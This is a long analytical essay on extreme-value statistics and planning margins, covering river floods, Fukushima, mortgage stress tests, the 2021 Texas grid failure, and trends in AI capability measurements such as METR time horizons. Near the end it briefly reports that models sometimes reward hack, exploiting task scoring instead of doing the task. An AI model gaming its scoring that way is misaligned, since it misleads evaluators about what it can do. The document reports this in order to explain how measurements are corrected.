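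In the drifting river, suppose the planner uses the highest of the last 20 yearly maxima as a bound for next year. The chance of exceeding it is 7.5%, compared with 4.8% without drift. Even if the planner knows the exact drift, the inequality guarantees only that this chance is below about 36%, because it must cover any change that moves the distribution equally far. Using the last 100 maxima gives a higher bound, and the chance of exceeding it is 4.9%, compared with 1% without drift. But the inequality then guarantees only that the chance is below about 80%, because the oldest maxima come from a very different distribution.

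Barber and colleagues recommend giving less weight to older observations when the process drifts. They tested this on Australian electricity data. For a substantial period, ordinary conformal ranges contained far fewer than the targeted 90% of outcomes, while the weighted ranges stayed close to the target. Weighting helps when the recent past resembles the near future, but if the process jumps just before the next observation, all the old data may be equally misleading.

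Anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum of distances is small. The planner can't check this from the record alone, because the distances depend on the distribution of a value that nobody has observed. A useful bound on the future therefore needs an assumption about how much the process can change.

### Whether to model the change

Hydrologists disagree about whether to assume stationarity. Milly and colleagues declared it dead as a default for water planning. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) replied in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* that it is "immortal", because it is a property of models and every useful model needs some feature that stays the same. Even a model with a trend leaves unexplained scatter, which the analyst has to treat as stationary.

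They also argued that a non-stationary model needs a known function that describes how the probabilities change over time. If the planner knows only that the mean may wander at random, that wandering is another source of randomness. Suppose yearly values have standard deviation s₁ around their mean, and the mean varies independently each year with standard deviation s₂. The combined process is stationary, with standard deviation √(s₁² + s₂²). Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would accept a trend if planners have good information about its cause, such as the growth of the urban area that drains into a river. They warned that unreliable projections can make estimates more biased and more variable.

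This is a good reason not to invent a trend. But in their example the mean takes a new value every year, and a mean that shifts once and stays there is a harder case. Data from before the shift contain no information about s₂, so the planner has to choose it on other grounds. That choice is also an assumption about change, even if the resulting model is stationary.

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) made a more practical objection in *Stationarity is undead*, after reworking three published examples from American rivers. A model with a trend assumes that the trend will keep the same form for the whole life of a structure. When analysts choose that form only because it fits the data, they add uncertainty and may not improve the estimates. Unless the mechanism behind the change is well understood, Serinaldi and Kilsby recommend a stationary model that properly allows for uncertainty, including the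 uncertainty caused by runs of wet or dry years.

The river example shows when their objection holds. With 30 yearly maxima, the standard error of a fitted slope is about 0.54 units a year. If the planner extends the fitted line another 50 years, the slope error alone typically puts the estimate off by 35 units in either direction. If the true drift is 0.5 units a year, the stationary model, which leaves out the trend, gives an estimate about 33 units too low. The stationary model therefore has a slightly lower average squared error.

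For a levee, though, underestimating the flood level does more harm than overestimating it by the same amount. Even if the levee is built to the correct 100-year level, a drift of 0.5 units a year raises the chance of a flood over it within 50 years from 39% to 64%. Serinaldi and Kilsby are right that a short record may not justify a trend term, but the trend could still be large enough to matter, and their allowance for uncertainty would have to include it.

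Evidence from Spain and Portugal supports their concern about the choice of model. *Return level estimations for extreme rainfall over the Iberian Peninsula* (Acero, Parey and colleagues, 2024) used rainfall from 76 gauges between 1961 and 2010 to estimate the 20-year level for 2020. It compared a method based on seasonal maxima with one based on all values above a high threshold. For present-day levels, the two methods disagreed at no more than three gauges in any season. After the researchers extended trends in each method's parameters, the methods disagreed at 10 gauges in autumn, 11 in winter and 5 in spring. Often one method found a trend in a parameter where the other didn't.

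When Acero and colleagues instead extended trends in the mean and variance of daily rainfall, the methods disagreed at only one gauge in autumn, one in spring and none in winter. Using more of the data evidently made the extrapolation less sensitive to the choice of method. But the closer agreement could not show that the trends would continue, and if they didn't, both methods would be wrong.

Slater and colleagues also describe the case for non-stationary models. They quote Villarini and colleagues, who argue that the main issue for engineers is not whether a 30-year shift is a temporary excursion within a longer stable record. A levee built for the next few decades has to withstand the floods of those decades, whatever the average over several centuries. On this view, a trend is worth modelling when it has a plausible physical cause and is reasonably predictable. This position is closer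 to Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's than the slogans suggest, though the two sides differ about how reliable climate projections are.

When a trend is very slow, a planner can still apply the ordinary stationary formula to each year separately as an approximation. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, set a limit, a, on how many years the return period of a fixed level may rise or fall per calendar year. In their best case, with a = 0.05, the method was about 5% off the full non-stationary calculation.

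The river drifts much faster than that tolerance allows. The return period of a flood at 192 starts at 100 years and initially falls by about 5 years per calendar year, 100 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the location could rise by only about 0.01 units a year, or half a unit over 50 years. A looser limit of a = 1 would allow 0.2 units a year at first, but with a larger error. Calvani and Perona assume that the planner already knows the trend, so their method shortens the calculation but doesn't help the planner find the trend or predict whether it will last.

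### Trends too slow to detect

In *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, Felici, Lucarini and colleagues tested how well analysts can detect a trend they know is there. They slowly increased the temperature difference between the equator and the pole in a simplified model of the atmosphere, then fitted extreme value distributions to the yearly maxima of the model's total energy. In one test with their slowest trend, the best fit to 100 yearly maxima was stationary, meaning it included no trend, and its extrapolations were "completely wrong". Fits to 500 and 1,000 maxima agreed much better with an estimate based on 2,000.

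A longer record didn't always solve the problem. With 5,000 maxima, none of Felici and colleagues' simple trend models fitted adequately, because the energy responded to the temperature difference in a complicated way over such a large range. They called the underlying difficulty the *trend dilemma*. A trend must be fast enough to show up within the available record, but slow enough that conditions stay nearly constant while the analyst collects enough extremes to estimate their distribution, and these two requirements may conflict.

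A planner on the levee river who starts measuring when the drift begins faces the first part of this dilemma. After 20 years, an ordinary straight-line test on the yearly maxima, at the 5% significance level, has only about a one in six chance of detecting a rise of 1 unit a year. After 40 years the chance is about four in five, but by then there is a 73% chance that at least one flood has gone over the levee.

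## Planning margins that past data made too small

The drifting river has known probabilities, but when a real margin fails, investigators have to work out whether the underlying process had changed at all. They have established which record the planners used, how the planners derived a margin from it and how far short that margin fell in four well-documented cases: the division of the Colorado River, the tsunami defences at Fukushima Daiichi, the capital of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the Texas power supply in February 2021. A change in the underlying process seems to have been the main cause only in the mortgage case.

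### The Colorado River

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 gave the states upstream of Lee Ferry, Arizona, the use of 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year, and the states downstream the same. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) According to Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact*, the negotiators assumed that an average of 16.4 million acre-feet a year flowed past Lee Ferry. That left 1.4 million for Mexico and future development, a margin of just under 9% of the assumed flow.

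Nobody had measured the river's flow at Lee Ferry before 1921. The US Reclamation Service started from measurements at a dam near Yuma, about 1,000 kilometres downstream, and subtracted the water that the Gila River added there. The negotiators then assumed that the other tributaries in between added as much water as evaporation removed.

Eugene La Rue, a hydrologist at the U.S. Geological Survey, worked from gauges upstream of Lee Ferry instead. He used the level of the Great Salt Lake to estimate the river's flow in the years before anyone had measured it. His average for 1895–1920 was 15.0 million acre-feet, the same amount that the compact allocated. He wrote to Herbert Hoover, who chaired the negotiations, and received a thank-you note.

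La Rue's own data included many unusually wet years. TreeFlow's *The first reconstruction of streamflow for Lees Ferry (1976)* describes a study that used the widths of tree rings to estimate older flows. The study found that 1905–1930 was the wettest period of that length in 400 years, and it estimated the long-run average at 13.5 million acre-feet. The Arizona Daily Star reported a later study that estimated the average at 14.6 million.

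A 1944 treaty guaranteed Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet a year, which brought the total promised to 16.5 million, slightly more than even the negotiators had thought the river carried. By 2022 the average flow over the previous 20 years was below 13 million. The shortfall of at least 3.5 million a year is two and a half times the original margin.

These estimates roughly explain the gap of about 3.4 million acre-feet between the assumed flow and the recent average. La Rue's figure suggests that 1.4 million of this came from an error in estimating the flow of the early years. Those years were also wet, which put his average 0.4 to 1.5 million above the two long-run averages. The remaining 0.5 to 1.6 million is a later decline, which Eos attributes partly to climate change. The estimating error and the wet years therefore account for more than half of the gap.

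Planners can be this wrong even about a stationary river if wet and dry years come in runs. In the 1976 reconstruction, the flow in 1573–1595 averaged 11.2 million acre-feet, 2.3 million below that study's long-run average. So an average over two decades can miss the long-run figure by more than the compact's whole margin. A planner who treated 20 consecutive years as 20 independent ones would have been far too confident in their average.

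The drought of 1931–1940 changed how the upstream states planned. According to Miltenberger (2026), it influenced their own compact of 1948 and the reservoir system that Congress authorised in 1956. Under the 1922 compact, those states must not reduce the flow at Lee Ferry below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. The new plans aimed to let them use their full share and still meet that obligation in a period like 1931–1940. This was safer than planning for an average year, but it again used a dry spell from a short record as the standard to withstand. Tree rings later showed longer or deeper droughts than any the gauges had recorded.

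### Fukushima Daiichi

When the utility TEPCO designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, engineers commonly used records of past tsunamis to estimate the largest one to expect. TEPCO chose the tsunami that had crossed the Pacific after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) lists the later estimates, in metres above a reference level at a nearby port:

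| Date | Basis of the estimate | Wave height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 |
| 2007 | Two prefectures' disaster plans | 4.7 to 5.0 |
| 2008 | Trial: magnitude 8.2 earthquake anywhere along the Japan Trench | 8.4 to 10.2 |
| 2008 | Trial: model of the tsunami of the year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
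| March 2011 | Estimated height of the actual wave | 13 |

The 2002 method came from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Analysts modeled faults from historical earthquakes, then varied the parameters until they found a tsunami higher than any on record. As with the hypothetical floods on the Mississippi, the components of this tsunami still came from the historical record. TEPCO raised the plant's seawater pumps after the 2002 estimate and again after the 2009 one.

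The actual wave was more than twice as high as the 2009 estimate and four times as high as the original one. The ground around the first four reactors stood at 10 metres. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* puts the water level around most of the main buildings at 14 to 15 metres, based on the marks the water left.

Written and instrumental records were too short for an event this rare. The Jogan tsunami of 869 flooded about as much of the Sendai Plain, to the north, as the 2011 tsunami did. By 2001 geologists had suggested that tsunamis of this kind might recur every 800 to 1,100 years. If one arrives every 1,000 years on average, independently of the last, a century of records has about a 10% chance of including one. A plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4% chance of being hit by one, which is high for an event that could cause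 meltdowns in several reactors.

In 2008, TEPCO estimated how high such a tsunami could reach. In its most severe trial calculation, the water ran up to 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, close to the 15.5 metres that the actual tsunami reached in 2011. TEPCO took no immediate countermeasures. Its staff later told the National Research Council's committee that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima and that nobody had settled the source of the 869 tsunami. The company asked the civil engineers to review the question, and the review was expected to take about three years.

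Japan's official hazard maps had the same weakness. They divided the north-eastern region into five zones and based each zone's earthquake probability on its own history, without allowing for an earthquake that ruptured several zones at once. The 2005 map put the maximum off Fukushima and the neighbouring prefecture at magnitude 7.7 to 8.0, but the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0. Older measurements may have contributed to the error, because readings on one widely used magnitude scale barely rise above 8, however large the earthquake. On that scale the 2011 earthquake measured only 8.2. Other subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, had produced four earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more in the previous century, so a planner who used worldwide records would have had more evidence that such an earthquake was possible.

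This account holds even if neither the sea nor the fault had changed. But the plant's backup systems failed together. The earthquake cut every outside power line, and the flood then disabled most of the generators, batteries, pumps and electrical panels meant to take over. Several backup generators protect well against mechanical faults that occur independently, but much less against a 13-metre wave when most of them are at an elevation of 2 metres.

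Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that planners grossly underestimated the earthquake. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2016) acknowledges that TEPCO's assumed tsunami heights came from the society's 2002 method, whose developers faced criticism for it. The National Research Council's committee found TEPCO's lack of urgency after 2008 puzzling, but warned that defences against the 10-metre wave in the trial calculations might not have kept out the larger one that came, though they might have given operators more time to restore power.

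### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans in 2008. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions, plus 30% for management and operational risks. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed this test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business.

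The law required OFHEO to start from the worst loan losses on record in any group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population, over a period of at least two years. OFHEO chose loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. It then used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how the chance of default depends on factors such as a loan's age and the borrower's equity. Each quarter it applied that model to the companies' current loans, assuming that house prices everywhere would follow the path they had taken in one south-central region from 1984 to 1993. On that path, prices rose 2% over the first ten quarters and later fell 11% from their peak.

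Both companies reported capital well above this requirement in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury. House prices had fallen 18% from their peak, the largest national decline since the price indices began.

The mild price scenario was only part of the problem. Frame and colleagues gave OFHEO's default model the actual path of prices and interest rates, so any remaining error came from the model. It still predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5% at the end of 2007, when the true rate was 2.0%. In 2008 the true rate reached 2.5%, but the prediction hardly changed.

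OFHEO had never re-estimated the model. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan covered more than 90% of the home's price was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan covered less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio was 16. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter using the latest seven years of data, its errors after 2006 fell by about half.

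They then added variables OFHEO had left out, and the forecasts improved again. Local unemployment and county-level house prices helped most, while credit scores and loan documentation made little difference. Some of the apparent change in borrowers' behaviour may therefore come from variables missing from the model. Either way, a relationship OFHEO had treated as fixed did not hold in the new market.

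The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed. Under OFHEO's own price scenario, its model put the losses to be covered at 0.51% by the time of the government takeover. The re-estimated model put them at 1.7%, and the version with extra variables at about 3.7%, seven times the original figure. Given the actual fall in prices, the version with extra variables would have shown losses above the legal minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

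Even a much better model would have given little warning before then, because the test covered only loans that the companies already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. A test in 2005 could not have included them without assumptions about how many new loans the companies would take on and how risky those loans would be. In 2002, Congress's audit office had advised against such assumptions because they were speculative.

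The test may also have influenced the companies' behavior. OFHEO published every equation so that anyone could reproduce the test, which made the test cumbersome to change. Frame and colleagues think this also allowed the companies to take risks that the model captured badly. They found only a modest decline in the lending standards they could measure, so such risk-taking was probably not the main reason for the losses.

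### Texas in February 2021

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas power grid, expected to have plenty of electricity for the winter of 2020–21. ERCOT (2020) forecast peak demand of 57,699 megawatts, based on normal weather during the peaks of 2004 to 2018. Demand had reached 65,915 megawatts in January 2018, according to San Marcos Corridor News' *ERCOT Analyzes Electric Supply For Upcoming Fall And Winter Seasons*, so the forecast was 12% below a peak less than three years old. In its preliminary assessment, ERCOT also expected 8,617 megawatts of generation to be out of service in normal winter weather.

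The *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) from NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, listed 82,284 megawatts of resources. Almost 16,000 megawatts would be left over after expected outages and peak demand. S&P Global (2021) put the reserve margin at 50.3% by the industry's usual measure, which ignores outages. ERCOT said it had studied both normal and extreme conditions and believed the supply was sufficient.

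In mid-February 2021, Arctic cold spread over Texas and the neighbouring states. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint inquiry by NERC and FERC, the federal energy regulator, found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable in ERCOT for more than two consecutive days. The winter peak was 69,871 megawatts, 21% above the forecast. Operators in Texas and nearby grids had to cut off a combined 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest deliberate disconnection in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died during the event, most from causes connected to the outages.

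The planners had underestimated both demand and outages, but the outages mattered much more. With only the expected 8,617 megawatts out of service, the grid could have met the record peak with about 3,800 megawatts to spare. With demand at the forecast peak but 34,000 megawatts unavailable, it would have been about 9,400 megawatts short. With both errors, the shortage comes to about 21,600 megawatts. These estimates are rough because they compare a single peak with a two-day average and leave out the generation that operators need to hold in reserve.

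The cold evidently made many units fail at once, because independent breakdowns could not plausibly have caused outages on this scale. Suppose ERCOT's resources had consisted of 400 equal units, each with the 10.5% chance of being out of service implied by the normal forecast. If the units failed independently, the total capacity out of service would have a standard deviation of about 1,260 megawatts, and 34,000 megawatts would be 20 standard deviations above the average.

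The cold also disrupted the fuel supply to power stations. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports that US natural gas production fell by 28% between 4 and 17 February. Of the 1,045 generating units across the region that failed, lost output or could not start, 604 burned gas. When operators cut off customers to save the grid, they also cut off some facilities that supplied gas to power stations. ERCOT set its allowances for demand and outages separately, and for normal weather, so they could not account for cold increasing both at once.

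The owners' stated temperature limits for their equipment were not reliable bounds either. According to Donelan's (2021) mailing-list summary, *FERC releases final report on Texas power outages (2021)*, 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the minimum the units were supposed to withstand.

The past 15 years were also a short record for this purpose. Andrew Dessler, an atmospheric scientist interviewed by S&P Global (2021), described the February storm as a one-in-75-year event. If he is right, 15 years of weather had only an 18% chance of including one. The record did include a warning from 2011, when a storm that Dessler called a one-in-10-year event also forced power cuts in the region. ERCOT still used that storm to model peak demand for the winter after the disaster.

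ERCOT (2022) left outages from the second half of February 2021 out of its average for typical outages and put a comparable storm in a separate extreme scenario. This is reasonable if the average is meant to describe a normal winter, but a margin based on that average alone would not account for the worst two weeks in the record.

### Which failures came from a changing process

The cases had overlapping causes:

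| Case | Record too short | Record unrepresentative | Process changed | Failures occurred together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado River | Yes | Yes, wet years and a poor estimate of flow | Later, which added to the shortfall | Not a main cause |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Yes | Yes, without the geological evidence | No sign of it | Yes, flooded backup systems |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Yes for a national fall in prices | Yes, older loans and a regional slump | Yes | Yes, though the test applied one price path to all loans |
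| Texas | Yes | Yes, normal weather | Not needed to explain it | Yes, power stations and gas supply |

Stationarity clearly failed in the mortgage market, where the relationship between borrowers' equity and their chance of default changed within a few years. It has probably failed on the Colorado as well, but the compact promised too much water even for the river's flow over the previous four centuries. At Fukushima and in Texas, planners could have assumed stationarity and still prepared for much worse events.

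More history improves estimates in some of these cases and worsens them in others. Four centuries of tree rings gave a better estimate of the Colorado River's flow than 20 years of measurements, and evidence from the year 869 was the best local guide to the 2011 tsunami. For mortgages, Frame and colleagues got better forecasts by discarding data more than seven years old. Applying the same cutoff to tsunamis would have discarded nearly all the useful evidence. In Texas, more years of normal weather would not have revealed how many power stations fail in a severe freeze.

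A short window has a drawback even in a changing market, because the most recent seven years may include no fall in prices. The planner then still needs an older slump, or one from another country, to decide how severe the scenario should be. Estimating how borrowers respond to falling prices may therefore require a different record from estimating how far prices can fall.

Dependence between failures is a separate problem from non-stationarity. A severe freeze can be equally likely every year and still disable hundreds of power stations at once. If planners estimate each station's reliability correctly but multiply the failure probabilities as though the stations were independent, they will underestimate the chance of many stations failing together, however long and stable the record is.

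### Famous failures are a selected sample

These cases are famous because the margins failed, so they can't show how often planners set margins too low. Suppose planners have built 1,000 defences and calculated that each has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If they are right, about ten will fail each year even though nobody has made a mistake. If the true chance is 5%, about 50 will fail each year. A historian could easily find four disasters to write about in either case, and the two accounts might look the same.

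The size of the shortfalls is not representative either. Historians are more likely to study a wave four times the design height than one that exceeds it by 10 centimetres. Climate scientists could rank the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest against other extremes because they had temperatures for land areas around the world. These four cases do not come from a comparable record of planning margins, which would also include margins that were large enough.

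Some margins did hold, including others on the same Japanese coast. The tsunami at the Onagawa nuclear plant was also about 13 metres high, and the earthquake's epicentre was closer, but the main part of the site stood at 14.8 metres and stayed dry. However, land near the plant sank by more than a metre during the earthquake. If the site sank as much, its margin shrank from about 1.8 metres to less than 0.8. Water still flooded a basement and disabled two emergency generators.

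The National Research Council describes the outcome at three more plants. At Tokai Daini, a wave of 5.4 metres flooded one generator's cooling pump but not the main site, which stood at 8 metres. The wave at Fukushima Daini was about 9 metres, well above the 5.2 metres TEPCO had estimated. One outside power line survived there, and workers replaced damaged pump motors and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable in time to cool the reactors. The fifth plant, Higashidori, lost outside power, but its equipment was not damaged. Only one of the five plants had a meltdown, but this is weak evidence about nuclear plants in general because all five faced the same earthquake.

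The Mississippi levees withstood nine significant floods after 1927, which is better evidence that their margin was adequate than a quiet period would be. OFHEO's default model had only small errors from 2002 to 2006, but house prices had not yet started to fall, so those years were a weak test of its margin.

Selection affects the warnings too. After each disaster, investigators could find someone who had been right, such as La Rue, or a calculation that had come close, such as TEPCO's 2008 trials, but they had much less reason to look for warnings that came to nothing. TEPCO had estimates ranging from 4.7 to 10.2 metres within about two years, and hindsight makes it easy to choose between them. To work out how often planners should act on such a warning, a researcher would also need to count the false alarms.

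The cases can show that particular mechanisms operate, and some of the comparisons within them are strong even if the disasters weren't typical. La Rue and the Reclamation Service produced different averages for the same river over a similar period. Frame and colleagues held the loans and house prices fixed and changed only the default model. Waves of about the same height hit the Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi plants, which stood at different elevations, although the plants also differed in other ways, such as how well their pumps were protected.

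A margin that failed may still have been a sensible choice when planners set it. Frame and colleagues argue that a house-price scenario severe enough to ensure Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could never fail might have made mortgages so expensive or scarce that the extra stability wasn't worth it. They therefore think the 11% scenario helps explain the failure, but they do not condemn the test for it. They are more critical of the assumption that prices would rise for the first ten quarters, because new loans are most likely to default in their first few years.

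## AI capability and compute trends as samples

Each point in a record of AI progress is a model that a company chose to build and an evaluator chose to test, on tasks that people wrote, whereas a river has a highest flood every year regardless of anyone's choices. Before extending a series of AI results, a statistician would ask how many independent points it has, how they were selected, whether the measurement method changed, and whether the process that produced them stayed the same. METR publishes enough about its time horizons to answer most of these questions.

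### Few models and fewer long tasks

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its time-horizon estimates, with more tasks and new software for running them. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the first version. The others were no longer available, would have needed a very different set-up, or had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Eleven of the 14 had the longest horizon so far when they came out. Three more points, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, cover the years before 2023 and are carried over from the first version.

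These points are not independent, because the models attempted largely the same tasks. If METR has misjudged how long a task takes a human, the error affects every model's horizon. METR runs each task six times, but more runs help less than more tasks would, because runs of the same task often have the same result. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

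Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 would take a human eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased group of people on unrealistic tasks. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in that a computer scores them, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. It also thinks its times are probably longer than experts would need, because the people it hired knew less about each task than someone who does similar work in their own job.

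If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. For example, if every time were twice as long as it should be, every true horizon would be half the reported one. But if the error grew with task length, so that true length increased only eightfold for every tenfold increase in reported length, a reported doubling time of 131 days would really be 145 days. METR has timed people on too few long tasks to rule out an error of that size.

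METR also selects which models enter the series, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. In August 2026 the list still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

A trend fitted to record-setting models also tends to include measurements that are too high by chance. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes. If two equally capable models had independent errors of that size, the higher measurement would typically be about 23% above the true value. With three models, the highest would be about 37% above it. The real effect is smaller because models tested on the same tasks share some of their errors. But the uncertainty is greatest for the newest models, so this bias probably makes the recent trend look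 slightly too steep.

### A changing instrument

When METR changed its tasks, the horizons of old models changed too:

| Model | First version, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
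| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are within METR's original margins of error, but the estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose, which makes progress look faster. A line through only the first and last models in the table gives a doubling time of 172 days with the old values and 151 with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

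The new software made less difference overall than the change in tasks, though it could matter for a single model. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR attributes most of the revisions to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The January figures do not include this correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the line through the first and last models would have a doubling time of 159 days instead of 151.

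METR also has to decide what counts as success. Models sometimes *reward hack*, meaning they get a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Software flags suspicious runs, human reviewers check them, and METR rescores some. If a model cheats often, these decisions can change its horizon a great deal. METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, depending on how it scored the cheating.

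The choice of success rate can even change which model ranks higher. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the first version was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had reached 2 hours 42 minutes and about 30 minutes, so Claude Opus 4.5 was far ahead at 50% but slightly behind at 80%. METR says the long-run trends at the two success rates are very similar, but a planner who needs reliable performance could have seen no advance in that release.

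By early 2026 the best models were close to the test's *measurement ceiling*, the level above which it cannot measure a model's capability. When a model solves most of the hard tasks as well as the easy ones, METR has little data to determine where its fitted curve should fall. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. This was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier. David Rein of METR warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

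In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In this range, the test can't show whether progress is still on trend or has jumped ahead of it.

METR has since changed its task suite to measure longer horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports new results for public models. The new suite has more open-ended tasks, including some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6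 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. The longer tasks were necessary, but changing the suite again makes the newest results harder to compare with the old ones.

### How the window decides the bound

The doubling time also depends on the start year the analyst chooses for the trend. The last column of the table projects the horizon two years after Claude Opus 4.5, using version 1.1's doubling times and starting from METR's January estimate of 320 minutes for that model.

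| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days, with the three oldest models carried over | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 255 hours |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,610 hours |

The three projections come to less than two, more than six, and 40 working weeks of 40 hours each. They all start from the same model and differ only in which past models the analyst used to estimate the rate.

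METR's published margins of error do not account for the choice of window. For models from 2023 on, version 1.1 gives a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which would put the horizon after two years between about 124 and 603 hours. The projections from the other two windows both fall outside that range. METR calculates the range by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs, which measures how much the result depends on the tasks but not whether the rate changed in 2024.

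Using the long window means assuming one rate since 2019. It has the most models, but the oldest are very different from current ones. Using the short window means assuming that a faster period began around 2024 and will last, and it has fewer than 11 record-setting models. The mortgage market had the same trade-off, where seven years of recent data predicted defaults better but might not have included a fall in house prices.

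A forecaster could reasonably average the windows for a central estimate, but an upper bound has to cover the fastest rate that remains plausible. The 196-day doubling time is based on the most data, yet it gives the lowest projection in the table. Its extra data points come from 2019 to 2023 and are weak evidence of whether the recent rate will continue.

### The 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index

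Epoch AI's capabilities index, which depends less on any one set of tasks, also shows an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores over time and found that they met in April 2024. From then until December 2025, the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate seems to have changed once and then stayed fairly steady.

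The date of the break is less certain than the acceleration. Only a few models set a new high each year, so moving the break by several months may barely worsen the fit. Choosing the best of many possible dates also makes a break look more convincing than if the analyst had picked the date in advance. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out in December 2024, so if the April date is right, the acceleration started before the release of reasoning models, which people most often use to explain it.

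METR's shorter doubling time since 2024 supports the finding, though less strongly than data from a separate set of models would. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to METR's 131 days. But the rule comes from the models METR has tested, so the match partly reflects how the rule was derived.

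The index also has no natural unit. A steady gain of 14 points a year means steady progress only if a point represents as large an improvement near the top of the scale as it does lower down. Scaling the same benchmark results differently could make the line bend upward or level off.

A single score can also hide differences between fields. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra first on Epoch AI's index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. If the harm a planner worries about depends on software skills, the overall trend follows Astra even though Claude Fable 5.1 is the stronger model in that field.

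### Missing values for training compute

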